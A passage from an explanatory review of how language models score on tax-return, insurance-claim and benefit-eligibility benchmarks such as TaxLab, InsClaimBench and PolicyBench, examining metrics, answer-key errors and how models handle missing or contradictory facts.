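The published numbers don't support this. Every five-in-a-row score is within about 0.2 points of the first-attempt score raised to the fifth power (0.772^5 = 0.274). This calculation is valid only if a model has the same chance of success on every question. If a model always got the same 77 percent of questions right and always got the rest wrong, its five-in-a-row score would be 77 percent. Real models are somewhere between these extremes, since some questions are easier than others. Rivet's figures are the lowest values consistent with the first-attempt scores, so the actual drop could be much smaller. Measuring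 it would require counting the results of repeated runs.

The way a model approaches a return also seems to affect its consistency. *Realm* (2026), a test by the commercial benchmark maker micro1, describes how three models approached complete returns in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 usually reasoned at length and then wrote one program to calculate the whole return. Its results varied little between runs, but it had no chance to correct mistakes along the way. GPT-5.4 worked in many small steps, running calculations and looking up IRS rules as it went. It scored higher on average but was less consistent, because its results depended heavily on the early steps.

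### Starting from the documents

Realm is also harder than TaxCalcBench because the models start from W-2s, investment statements and other documents, and must decide which forms to file. Experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each return, each checking one amount on one line. The average pass rate across the three models was about 50 percent for values that a model only has to copy from a document, 40 percent for intermediate results such as adjusted gross income, and 23 percent for final amounts such as the tax or refund.

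micro1 describes this as a cascade in which small errors build up along the calculation. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't account for the first figure, since copying a value requires no earlier calculation. A model that leaves out a form altogether also fails to copy the values that belong on it, so some of the trouble may lie in choosing the forms. No run scored above 0.89, so if the maximum is 1, none of the models produced a perfect return.

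### TaxLab

The most thorough test of this kind is *TaxLab* (2026), from DAPLab, a computer science lab at Columbia University. It covers US federal returns for 2025 and also tests whether a model asks for missing facts.

DAPLab first built an executable version of the tax rules, with 3,142 rules covering 63 tax issues. Each rule fills in one field on a form. It lists the facts and other fields it needs, the condition under which it applies, the effect on the field, and the official source. For example, section 213(a) of the tax code allows people to deduct only the part of their medical costs above 7.5 percent of adjusted gross income, so someone with an income of $80,000 and costs of $9,000 can deduct $3,000. One rule can calculate the $6,000 threshold and another can subtract it from the costs. A certified public accountant (CPA) checked every rule against its source.

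The 55 test cases come from a mixture of human and automated work:

1. A CPA designed ten representative cases.
2. A language model generated taxpayer facts that would bring many different rules into play.
3. The rule system calculated the correct return for each case and recorded which rules it had used.
4. A CPA reviewed all 55 cases and their returns.

DAPLab used the record in step 3 to measure how varied the cases are. Together, the cases cover all 63 issues, and a typical pair shares only about a fifth of its issues or rules.

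The model being tested receives some of the taxpayer's facts, a fixed offline collection of IRS guidance, an empty workbook containing the tax forms, and tools for editing it. DAPLab withholds the remaining facts, and the model can get them only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers just the specific question asked. A model that doesn't ask about other income, for instance, won't be told about it, and any guess it makes is an invented assumption. Each case has a 30-minute time limit.

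DAPLab reports three scores:

- *Final return accuracy* is the share of cases in which the final outcome on Form 1040 is correct.
- *Compliance field accuracy* is the share of important fields, chosen by a CPA, that are correct. It is a form of item accuracy.
- *Perfect filing accuracy* is the share of cases in which all of those fields are correct. It is a form of whole-case accuracy.

Among nine models, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest final return accuracy, 81.8 percent, and the highest field accuracy, 91.9 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 had the most perfect returns, 64.0 percent. (That isn't a whole number of cases out of 55, so DAPLab presumably averaged several runs.)

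Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8 percent of cases, but at most 64.0 percent of its returns were perfect, so at least one return in six had a correct outcome and a wrong field. Claude Sonnet 4 showed how this can happen when it subtracted the penalty from the interest. Such a mistake may cost the taxpayer nothing that year, but it can lead to a letter from the IRS if an amount on the return doesn't match what a bank or employer reported. Some fields also affect later years.

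The stronger models' errors are concentrated in a few issues, while weaker models made errors on a wider range. Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. No model got more than 91.9 percent of fields right, so its average error rate across fields is at least 8.1 percent. If DAPLab based the 5.2 figure on that average, the model got more than 40 percent of the medical fields wrong. This concentration suggests where a tax preparer reviewing a strong model's work might look first.

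DAPLab also tested the effect of the IRS documents. GPT-6 Astra's perfect filing accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with them, a difference of four cases out of 55, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

The scores probably don't match what an average taxpayer would see. The cases deliberately cover many unusual rules, while many real returns contain little more than wages and the standard deduction. But the simulated taxpayer answers clear questions clearly, while real people misremember things or don't understand what a preparer wants to know.

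### Why these scores don't form a trend

It is tempting to compare the 32 percent in TaxCalcBench in 2025 with the 64 percent in TaxLab in 2026 and conclude that models became twice as good in a year. But the two tests differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| | TaxCalcBench, 2025 | TaxLab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax year | 2024 | 2025 |
| Facts | all supplied | some available only by asking |
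| Reference material | line descriptions in the prompt | offline collection of IRS guidance |
| Tools | none | editable workbook |
| Cases | 51 fairly simple returns | 55 cases chosen to cover 63 issues |
| Fields scored | main lines of Form 1040 | fields chosen by a CPA |

Some of these differences make TaxLab harder and others make it easier, and nobody has measured their net effect. One difference is what the model can look up. Han and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 40 percent of the TaxCalcBench returns right without web search and 64 percent with it. That gain is larger than the apparent progress from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 5.5 without search. Models have almost certainly improved, but measuring by how much would require running old and new models on the same returns with the same materials.

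### German and Chinese tests

Tests from other countries mostly use exam questions instead of complete returns, and the published results are for older models.

*SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteuerEx, 115 questions from tax law exams at a German university. Students have to cite the right provisions and argue from them as well as calculate. The researchers split each reference solution into statements worth a certain number of points, and an AI model decides how many points an answer earns. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 39 percent of the points. The researchers' own model, which they trained on German tax material, got 28 percent, more than several general models at least twice its size.

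The 39 percent is a share of points, including partial credit, so it isn't comparable with the share of returns that are entirely correct. SteuerEx is also weak evidence about personal tax, because only four of its questions are on income tax, while 100 are on corporate tax or the fundamentals of tax law.

China has two larger tests. *TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,300 items on Chinese tax practice, from summarizing tax news to identifying tax crimes. In 500 of them, the model has to calculate an amount of tax, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right. Another 200 concern tax planning and combine text with numbers. In one example, a company times its repairs so that they don't count as a major overhaul and it can deduct them immediately. This raises the deduction from 68 to 3,100 and lowers the tax from 1,483 to 725. The model has to explain the plan and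 give all four numbers. The 19 models tested did worse at applying tax knowledge than at recalling or understanding it, and all of them struggled with the numerical reasoning.

The other test, *TaxReasoning*, is more informative about why models fail. Hu, Wu and colleagues wrote 940 calculation questions based on 90 recent Chinese tax documents. They tested 13 models working from memory, with several kinds of retrieval, and with exactly the documents each question required. They also gave 50 of the questions to accountants. Answers had to be within 0.2 percent of the correct amount. The table gives the percentage correct for the three best models and for OpenAI's o3.

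| | From memory | Searching while answering | Given the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 59 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 60 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 56 | 61 |
| OpenAI o3 | 20 | 45 | 51 |
| Accountants | 61 | 82 | – |

(The accountants in the middle column could consult any material they liked. Two people took each version of the test.)

For these models, searching while answering worked nearly as well as having the right documents. The larger problem was that even the best model got over a third of the questions wrong when it was given the correct rules. GPT-4o hardly improved, going from 13 to 15 percent. The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave from memory. In 29 the model picked or applied the wrong rule, in 14 it relied on invented or outdated law, in five it misunderstood the question, and only two were arithmetic mistakes.

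All the models in these three studies are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform. However, the order of difficulty matches the US results.

### Question sets and their answer keys

The IRS certifies volunteers who prepare returns for people on low and moderate incomes. *Performance of LLMs on VITA test* (Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and Chyi, 2025) tested six older models on 130 questions from the certification test, plus two reworded versions of each. The IRS doesn't publish the answers, so a CPA and a certified preparer worked them out independently and then compared their results. A third expert settled the two questions they couldn't agree on.

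GPT-4 correctly answered 83 percent of the basic multiple-choice questions in their original wording. It correctly answered 22 of the 45 open-ended questions, which usually require a calculation. These 45 consist of 15 questions, each in three wordings. A high score on a multiple-choice tax exam is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can calculate the answer.

Vals AI's *TaxEval* has 1,223 private questions, about a sixth of them numerical, and a model grades the answers. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because the scores have leveled off. As of September 2026, the top score was 80.4 percent. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.0 percent. It would be surprising if two years of development had improved tax knowledge by only 1.5 points. One possible explanation is that the answer key contains errors, so some correct answers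 are marked wrong.

The example that Vals AI publishes seems to contain such an error. Michael files jointly and has an adjusted gross income of $300,000 for 2023 before investments. He also has $20,000 of taxable interest, $15,000 of tax-free interest and a $40,000 profit on an artwork. The reference answer for the tax on his investments is $18,280, which is the sum of three amounts:

- 24 percent of the taxable interest, or $4,800
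- 28 percent of the profit on the artwork, or $11,200
- the 3.8 percent tax on net investment income, or $2,280

But 28 percent is only the maximum rate for collectibles. In 2023 the 24 percent bracket for joint returns went up to $364,200 of taxable income, and Michael's income including the investments is $360,000. The tax on the artwork profit is therefore at most 24 percent, or $9,600, which makes the total $16,680 with the standard deduction. Vals AI treats $18,280 as the correct answer, so it would have marked $16,680 wrong. It says that only one of the models it shows reached $18,280 and that the others calculated incorrectly.

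Answer keys that come from software can be wrong too. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked nine public tests, including RuleArena, whose tax problems also use Form 1040. On one line of the form, the taxpayer subtracts one amount from another and enters zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers left out the zero rule. In one case it used −$1,090 instead of zero and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap Xiao and Cai had measured between models.

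A scoring program distorted results even more in LegalBench, a collection of legal tests that includes 96 of SARA's tax cases. The program deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and marked it wrong. When Xiao and Cai corrected this, the scores of all three models they checked rose by more than 80 points.

TaxCalcBench and TaxLab also depend on software for their reference answers. Column Tax uses its engine commercially, and a CPA reviewed every return in TaxLab, so a large error is less likely in these two tests than in RuleArena. But the answer key is still worth checking when several strong models agree on a different answer.

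## Tests on health-insurance claims, subsidies and Medicaid eligibility

When an insurer receives a medical bill, it has to decide whether the policy covers the treatment and, if so, how much to pay. Processing a claim, like preparing a tax return, takes many small steps. But most steps in a claim are judgments about facts and wording, such as whether a treatment was necessary, and the arithmetic comes only at the end.

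*InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University in China, tests models on the whole claims process. Its 3,780 claims include 638 for medical bills and 627 on critical-illness policies, which pay out when someone gets a serious disease. The rest are car and property claims.

Insurance experts, helped by language models, broke policy terms and insurance law down into single rules. Each rule is a statement that is true or false given the evidence in the claim. There are 86,656 such judgments in total, or about 23 per claim, and they belong to three groups that the researchers call modules:

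- *Contract and claim eligibility* covers whether the policy and the claimant meet the requirements for making a claim.
- *Event and causation* covers what happened and what caused the loss.
- *Coverage and exclusions* covers whether the policy pays for this kind of loss and whether an exclusion or exception applies.

The experts also wrote formulas that combine the rules into modules, combine the modules into a decision to pay or refuse, and calculate an amount from the facts. These formulas produce the reference answers.

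### A medical claim step by step

The researchers work through one claim on an illustrative medical policy:

1. The policy is in force, the event happened during the insurance period, and the claimant did not withhold information in a way that bars coverage. The eligibility module passes.
2. A covered medical event occurred, and the expenses were related to it, reasonable and necessary. It happened during the waiting period, when a new policy does not yet pay. But the policy makes an exception for accidents, and this was one, so the event module passes.
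3. The hospital, its location and the types of expense meet the policy's requirements, and no statute forbids payment. One exclusion looks relevant. An exclusion blocks payment only if the excluded circumstance is present, it is connected to the loss, the exclusion is legally valid, and no exception restores coverage. Here an exception does restore coverage, so the coverage module passes too.
4. All three modules pass, so the insurer has to pay. The bill is 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is for things the policy doesn't cover and 10,000 has already been matched to other compensation. That leaves 12,000.
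5. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, which is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan.

If only 6,500 yuan remained under the policy's limit, the benefit would be 6,500. If the insurer had already advanced 1,000 of the 7,000, it would now transfer 6,000.

Mistakes in this claim affect the payout by very different amounts. A model that misses the accident exception refuses the claim, and the patient loses the full 7,000 yuan. A model that fails to subtract the uncovered 2,000 gets 9,000. A model that mistakenly applies the payment schedule to 22,000 before subtracting the other compensation still gets the correct answer, 17,000 − 10,000 = 7,000. But if the other compensation had been 15,000, the same method would have given 2,000 instead of 3,500.

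### Payout decisions and amounts

The researchers tested six models. For each rule, the model received the claim file and the text of the rule. In separate requests, it then judged the three modules and decided whether to pay, with the claim file but without the list of rules or its earlier answers. If it decided to pay, the researchers asked for the amount in a further request. The amount had to be within one yuan or 0.01 percent of the reference answer, whichever was larger.

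The table gives the percentage of claims each model got right.

| Model | Payout decision, all claims | Payout decision, medical claims | Decision and amount, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77 | 72 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77 | 72 | 65 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74 | 65 | 48 |

These scores are not high for a yes/no decision, since always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. The combined score in the last column is also lenient, because the amount for a refused claim is zero and a model that correctly refuses gets credit for it without calculating anything.

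Kimi K2.6 made the most correct decisions but ranked fifth when the amount also had to be correct. An insurer that chose a model by its decisions alone could therefore get one that often miscalculates payments.

All six models were least accurate at deciding medical claims, even though a medical claim has about 17 rules, compared with 25 for a car claim and 28 for a property claim. The difficulty may come from judgments such as whether an expense was reasonable and necessary. The researchers don't give separate results for medical amounts, but the best model decided about 74 percent of medical claims correctly, so no model can have got both the decision and the amount right more often than that.

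Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the material and got 96.8 percent of the payout decisions and 96.3 percent of the amounts right. They had the rules and the calculation instructions, so some of the 17-point gap between them and the best model probably reflects better information rather than better judgment. The claim files presumably contain some policy terms too, since a model could hardly get an amount right to the yuan without knowing the payment schedule.

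The scores are also only a rough guide to how well models would handle US health-insurance claims. These can involve a yearly deductible and different prices for hospitals outside the insurer's network, and the worked example includes neither. Stronger models than these six are now available.

### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest item accuracy of the six models, judging 95.48 percent of single rules correctly. It also had the highest whole-case accuracy, but it got every rule right in only 36.9 percent of claims.

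Simple multiplication comes close to predicting this. With independent errors, the chance of getting all 23 judgments right is 0.9548^23, or about 35 percent. The same calculation works much less well for some of the other models:

| Model | Single rules right | Whole claims right, if errors were independent | Whole claims actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 35% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 28% | 32% |
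| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% | 13% | 15% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 7% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 4% | 27% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got six times as many claims entirely right as the calculation predicts, because its errors were concentrated in fewer claims. In claims where it made a mistake, it misjudged four rules on average, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy on single items is therefore a poor substitute for counting whole cases, and it can even reverse the ranking of two models. Kimi K2.6 judged more single rules correctly than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but got only about half as many whole claims right.

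The close match for GPT-5.6 Sol is partly luck, because its errors weren't independent and evenly spread either. In 44 percent of property claims, the model misapplied the rule for deciding whether an expense falls under an exclusion in the contract. These 550 mistakes make up about a seventh of all its wrong judgments. For a given item accuracy, a few very hard rules lower whole-case accuracy, while errors that fall in the same claims raise it, and for this model the two effects roughly cancel.

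In 48 percent of all claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged at least one rule but still reached the right decision. These made up 60 percent of the claims it decided correctly. In another 5 percent of claims, it judged every rule correctly but reached the wrong decision.

In this test, models often gave inconsistent answers to related questions about the same claim. The researchers describe these results as a loss of reliability along a chain of decisions, a description that fits the reference answers better than the models. The experts' formulas calculate each decision from the rules below it, but the models answered each question separately, so a wrong answer about a rule could not directly cause a wrong payout. The test doesn't show how well a system would do if it put a model's judgments about single rules into the experts' formulas.

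The results for the three modules may have a similar explanation. Every model did worst on event and causation, getting 70 to 76 percent right, while the experts did best on it, at 97.6 percent. In the worked example, this module includes the waiting period, which someone could easily mistake for a question of coverage. A model without the list of rules may have assigned different issues to the module. That would also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes there came with a wrong payout decision 42 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for its mistakes in the other two modules.

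### The experts' puzzling scores

The experts judged 93.99 percent of individual rules correctly and got every rule right in 92.46 percent of claims. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if errors were independent, 93.99 percent accuracy per rule would mean getting all 23 rules right in only about 24 percent of claims.

Both figures can be true only if the errors are concentrated in a small share of claims. The roughly 6 percent of judgments that were wrong would all have to fall in the 7.5 percent of claims that contained any error. If claims have similar numbers of rules, the experts must have misjudged about 80 percent of the rules in those claims, or 18 out of 23. That would be an odd pattern for four people's ordinary mistakes, although an experienced claims handler might misread a single file that badly.

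The disagreement between experts points to the same problem. Two experts reviewed each claim in the sample, and each pair disagreed on nearly 9 percent of judgments. If each expert got about 92.5 percent of claims entirely right, these disagreements would all fall in at most 15 percent of the claims, and the two experts would have disagreed on more than half of the rules in those claims.

The researchers most likely calculated the 92.46 percent differently from the models' figures or made a mistake in it, so it would be unwise to conclude that experts get 92 percent of claims entirely right and the best model 37 percent. The experts' payout scores don't depend on this figure and look plausible.

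GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.5 percent on single rules and the experts scored 94.0 percent, but this is weak evidence that the model is better at judging rules. The experts disagreed with the answer key on 6 percent of judgments and with each other on even more, so some of the reference answers are probably debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the claims, so its 1.5-point lead could reflect how closely its reading matches the writer's.

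### Claims that differ in one fact

The 3,780 claims consist of 375 originals and 3,405 variants. Each variant changes the facts behind one judgment so that the correct answer to that judgment reverses, and keeps everything unrelated the same. The models judged the original and the variant separately. Comparing a model's answers can show whether it responds to the facts that matter or mostly gives the usual answer for that kind of claim.

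In the medical example, changing the accident to an illness removes the exception to the waiting period, so the event module should fail and the payout should drop from 7,000 yuan to zero. If the accident instead happened after the waiting period ended, the judgment about the waiting period should change, but the module should still pass and the payout should stay at 7,000 yuan.

When the correct answer to a rule differed between two versions of a claim, GPT-5.6 Sol judged both versions correctly 84 percent of the time, and the other models did so 69 to 84 percent of the time. In almost all the failures, the model gave the same answer to both versions. Scores were higher for rules whose answer stayed the same, with GPT-5.6 Sol judging both versions correctly 94 percent of the time. Average accuracy therefore overstates how well these models handle a decisive fact, because most of the rules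 in a claim don't depend on that fact.

Models did even worse on modules. When a model had judged a module correctly in the original claim, it still got the variant wrong in 29 to 40 percent of the cases where the answer should have changed.

The researchers also looked at pairs in which a model had correctly judged all the changed rules and calculated the original payout. In 9 to 19 percent of these pairs, the model still got the variant's payout wrong. Sometimes it failed to change the amount, and sometimes it changed an amount that should have stayed the same.

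A model can also get the payout right while misjudging the claim. Suppose a statute forbids payment of the medical claim, so the correct amount is zero. Changing the accident to an illness adds a second reason to refuse, but the amount is still zero, so a model that misses the second reason gets both payouts right. In pairs where a module changed but the payout did not, and the model got both payouts right, the models misjudged a changed module 27 to 68 percent of the time. Each percentage is imprecise because it comes from only 111 to 147 pairs.

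Under the experts' formula, a claim is payable only if all three modules pass. When a module changes but the payout doesn't, another module has usually already failed, so most of these pairs must be claims that the insurer should refuse in both versions. The hidden mistake would matter if the claimant appealed. A claimant who persuaded the insurer that the statute didn't apply would expect to be paid, and only then would anyone discover the problem with the waiting period.

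### Claims written by a model

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claim files. For each rule, it produced evidence that made the rule true or false, then combined this evidence into a complete file. It may have had an advantage when it later judged the same files.

To test this, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, write a second set of claims. For each type of insurance, each of the six models' accuracy on payout decisions differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between the two sets, and no difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on DeepSeek's claims as on its own, which is fairly good evidence that writing the claims gave it no advantage on payout decisions. But the comparison didn't cover single rules, where an advantage would be most likely.

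The second set also shares the main weakness of the first. A model wrote the evidence to settle each rule, so the files are tidier than real ones. The researchers acknowledge that real claim files can have missing or conflicting evidence. They keep the full list of rules private, so outsiders can't check most of the answer key.

### PolicyBench

Calculating subsidies and eligibility for public coverage requires less interpretation than assessing an insurance claim, but more knowledge of current parameters. The main test of these calculations is by PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that offers a free calculator for taxes and benefits in the US and UK (Digital Government Hub, *Project Snapshot*, 2022). *policyengine* (Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the organization's software as also a tool for microsimulation, which applies tax and benefit rules to many individual households to estimate the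 effect of a policy.

PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) uses this calculation engine to produce its reference answers. (An unrelated test of how well models understand policy has the same name.) As of September 30, 2026, the US part covered 46 models, 100 households and 18 outputs. The table shows some of the results, with each model's percentage of exact answers and running cost.

| Model | Exact answers | Cost per household |
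|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 95.0% | $0.027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.7% | $0.067 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.6% | $0.090 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.1% | $0.002 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | $0.126 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% | $0.257 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | $0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | $0.067 |

PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* takes its households from an enhanced version of the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey. The models must apply the 2026 rules from memory, without web search or a calculator. The outputs include federal and state taxes, tax credits and benefits. The premium tax credit is a separate output, and the models answer yes or no on coverage under public programs such as Medicaid.

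The PolicyBench scores give the share of individual answers that are correct, so they are not directly comparable with the much lower scores for tax returns, where the best models got about 40 percent of returns exactly right without search. At 95 percent accuracy and 18 answers per household, a model makes an average of about 0.9 errors per household. If the errors were independent, about 40 percent of households would have no errors. The real share is probably higher, but it could be well below 95 percent.

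Many of the answers are probably easy, too. Most households don't qualify for most benefits, so the correct answer is often zero or no. If 15 of the 100 households should get a premium tax credit, a model that answered zero for every household's credit would make 15 mistakes in 1,800 answers and lose less than one point. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate the credit for a family entitled to it.

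The credit is also hard to calculate without looking up the local benchmark premium, which it depends on. The Congressional Budget Office notes that premiums within a region can be up to three times as high for older adults as for younger ones. Unless the question includes the premium, a model would have to produce the right figure for the place and ages from its training data. A mistake about Medicaid eligibility can also make the credit wrong, because people eligible for Medicaid generally can't get the credit.

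To address the problem of easy zeros and yes/no answers, PolicyEngine has a second score that weights answers by their effect on the household's finances, counting health coverage at its estimated dollar value. Wrongly telling a family that it can't get Medicaid therefore lowers a model's score more than a small mistake in a tax credit.

The required answer format can affect scores as much as the choice of model. PolicyEngine required some models to answer through a fixed form, which turned off extended reasoning in some Claude models. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 percent this way and 90.0 percent with reasoning on, which would have moved it from 20th place to 10th. Claude Fable 5.1 reasoned in both runs, but its score rose from 90.8 to 91.7 percent when the answer format changed. A difference of about a point between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

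PolicyEngine describes its reference answers as "not administrative truth", since they come from its software and not from decisions by the IRS or a Medicaid office.

### Giving the models a calculator

An earlier version of the test compared models with and without the PolicyEngine calculator. *PolicyBench v2* (MaxGhenis, 2026), a set of changes posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives results for three models on 14 outputs, including Medicaid, for 100 invented households. The households had incomes from zero to $500,000 and up to four children, and lived in 12 states.

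Without the calculator, 70.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were within 10 percent of the reference answer, compared with 62.1 percent of GPT-5.2's and 61.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With it, the three models gave 4,200 answers in total, all exactly right.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, mainly because the calculator was the same software that had produced the answer key. Its output would match as long as it received the right household details. The test program ensured this in at least some cases by filling in the details whenever a model left them out. It also took each answer directly from the calculator instead of the model's reply, so a model could have misreported the result to the user and still been marked correct. MaxGhenis switched to this method because the program had been treating income figures in the replies as the answers.

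The experiment shows that these models will use a calculator when they have one, and that this removes errors in parameters and arithmetic insofar as the calculator is right. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can turn a person's description into the right inputs. If a model invents an assumption, such as that nobody in a family is offered coverage at work, the calculator will return a precise answer for the wrong household.

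The difference between the 62 to 72 percent from February 2026 and the 95 percent from September does not measure progress either, because PolicyEngine changed the households, the outputs and the scoring in between. The earlier outputs included net income, which is right only if a model gets nearly all of the taxes and benefits right, so a single mistake could count twice.

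## Experiments with missing and contradictory facts

Most of the tests described so far supply every fact the calculation needs, and the facts are consistent. But people asking about their own taxes or benefits leave things out and sometimes contradict themselves. A model can then ask about the missing or contradictory facts, decline to answer, or invent an assumption and calculate anyway.

### Damaged tax cases

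Sadowski and Chudziak altered SARA's tax cases in two ways. They removed a number that the calculation needs, such as a salary, from 78 cases. In another 108, they inserted a sentence that contradicts a stated fact about marital status (49 cases), filing status (38) or dependents (21). A language model rewrote the cases, but the contradictory sentences came from a fixed list, and the researchers reviewed every case by hand.

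The six models got the same instructions as on the undamaged cases, which let them leave the answer blank if the facts did not determine the tax. The table shows the three versions of one case. Alice and Bob married in February 2017, and the question is how much tax Alice owes for that year.

| Version | Income | Filing status | GPT-5 mini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice $39,212, Bob none | separate | $6,621 (correct) |
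| Number removed | Alice "had income", Bob none | separate | blank (correct) |
| Contradiction inserted | Alice $39,212, Bob none | joint and separate | $6,621 |

The contradiction affects the tax owed. Under SARA's rules for 2017, if Alice files separately, her deduction and exemptions total $7,000, which leaves taxable income of $32,212 and a tax of $6,621. If the couple files jointly, the deduction and exemptions total $10,000, and the tax is 15 percent of the remaining $29,212, or about $4,382. Nothing in the third version shows which return they filed, so GPT-5 mini's answer could be more than $2,200 too high.

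The next table gives the results as percentages of cases, averaged over three runs. An answer counts as the original if it is within 10 percent of the correct tax for the undamaged case.

| Model | Number missing: blank | Contradiction: blank | Contradiction: original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65 | 1 | 75 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 27 | 15 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 5 | 76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
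| GPT-5.2 | 60 | 7 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85 | 43 | 7 |

The first four models, the ones that did well on the unaltered cases, returned the original answer less than 2 percent of the time when a number was missing. This is limited evidence of caution, because a model that guessed the missing number would also be unlikely to reach the original answer. To get within 10 percent of $6,621, for example, it would have to guess Alice's pay to within about $2,400.

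The share of blanks is more informative, and it varied a lot. Qwen3.7-Plus left only 27 percent of these cases blank and answered $0 in up to 47 percent, presumably often because it assumed the unstated amount was zero. Software that reads only the number can't distinguish this $0 from a tax bill that really is zero.

When an inserted sentence created a contradiction, the four accurate models mostly calculated as if it were not there. They returned the original answer in 63 to 76 percent of cases and left at most 15 percent blank. The last column is of little use for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because most of their answers to the original cases were also wrong.

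Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a model can't proceed when a missing number leaves a step with no input, but can use one of the two inputs when facts contradict each other. This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it because they removed only numbers and contradicted only categories. They did so because a missing category can often be inferred and two different salaries could look like a correction. A model might behave differently with a missing filing status or with two salaries.

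The models could return only a number or a blank, which also limits what these results show about chatbots. A good reply to the contradictory case would give the tax as $6,621 if the couple filed separately and $4,382 if they filed jointly. The results apply most directly to software that takes a single figure from a model and passes it on.

### Asking the same model to check the facts

The researchers then gave each model the same material but asked it to label the facts as sufficient and consistent, incomplete, or contradictory instead of calculating anything. The four accurate models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had answered $6,621, now pointed out that the couple could not have filed both jointly and separately.

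This suggests a safeguard that Sadowski and Chudziak call a contradiction gate. The software makes only one extra call to the model to check the facts, and if the model labels them a "contradiction", the software replaces the calculated answer with a blank. The table shows the effect in percent and the loss in percentage points.

| Model | Contradictions left blank, no check | Contradictions left blank, with check | Accuracy lost on undamaged cases |
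|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 77 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 15 | 78 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 80 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 83 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 71 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 78 | 0.0 |

The check sometimes wrongly flags a consistent case, and a correct answer is lost. Whether it is worth using depends on how common contradictions are. For GPT-5 mini, the check stops about 76 unsupported answers per 100 contradictory cases and loses about 5 correct ones per 100 consistent cases. If fewer than about 6 percent of a firm's cases contain a contradiction, the check loses more correct answers than it stops unsupported ones. It could still be worthwhile then, because a blank takes up a few minutes of someone's time and a wrong return can do much more harm. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the check caused no measurable loss of correct answers.

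The main weakness is that the same model calculates and checks, so a contradiction it tends to overlook can get past both steps. Even with the check, the four accurate models returned the original answer in 11 to 15 percent of contradictory cases. Checking with a different model might catch some of these, but the researchers didn't try it.

Simply repeating the calculation worked less well. Disagreement between a model's three runs flagged only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictions and raised more false alarms. But four of the six models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so this was not an entirely fair test of repetition.

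How often the check worked also depended on the subject of the contradiction. The four models flagged 95 to 97 percent of contradictions about filing status, 78 to 83 percent about marital status, and 30 to 59 percent about dependents. The low rate for dependents is partly reasonable, because a taxpayer can have a child and no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions on age, residence and support.

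The check does not work for missing facts. The models labeled 80 percent of the undamaged cases as missing something, typically a detail that SARA leaves out, such as the taxpayer's age. If the software also returned a blank for cases with that label, it would discard most of the correct answers.

Test builders also struggle to decide when a fact is missing. Xiao and Cai found two items with identical text in ShARC, a test in which a model must either answer a question about a rule or ask for clarification. The reference answer is "No" for one item and a request for clarification for the other, so a model could get both right only by chance.

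### Why a model abstains in one setting and guesses in another

The wording of the task clearly matters, since the same models missed contradictions when asked to calculate but reported them when asked to check. How developers train a model and what form its answer can take also matter.

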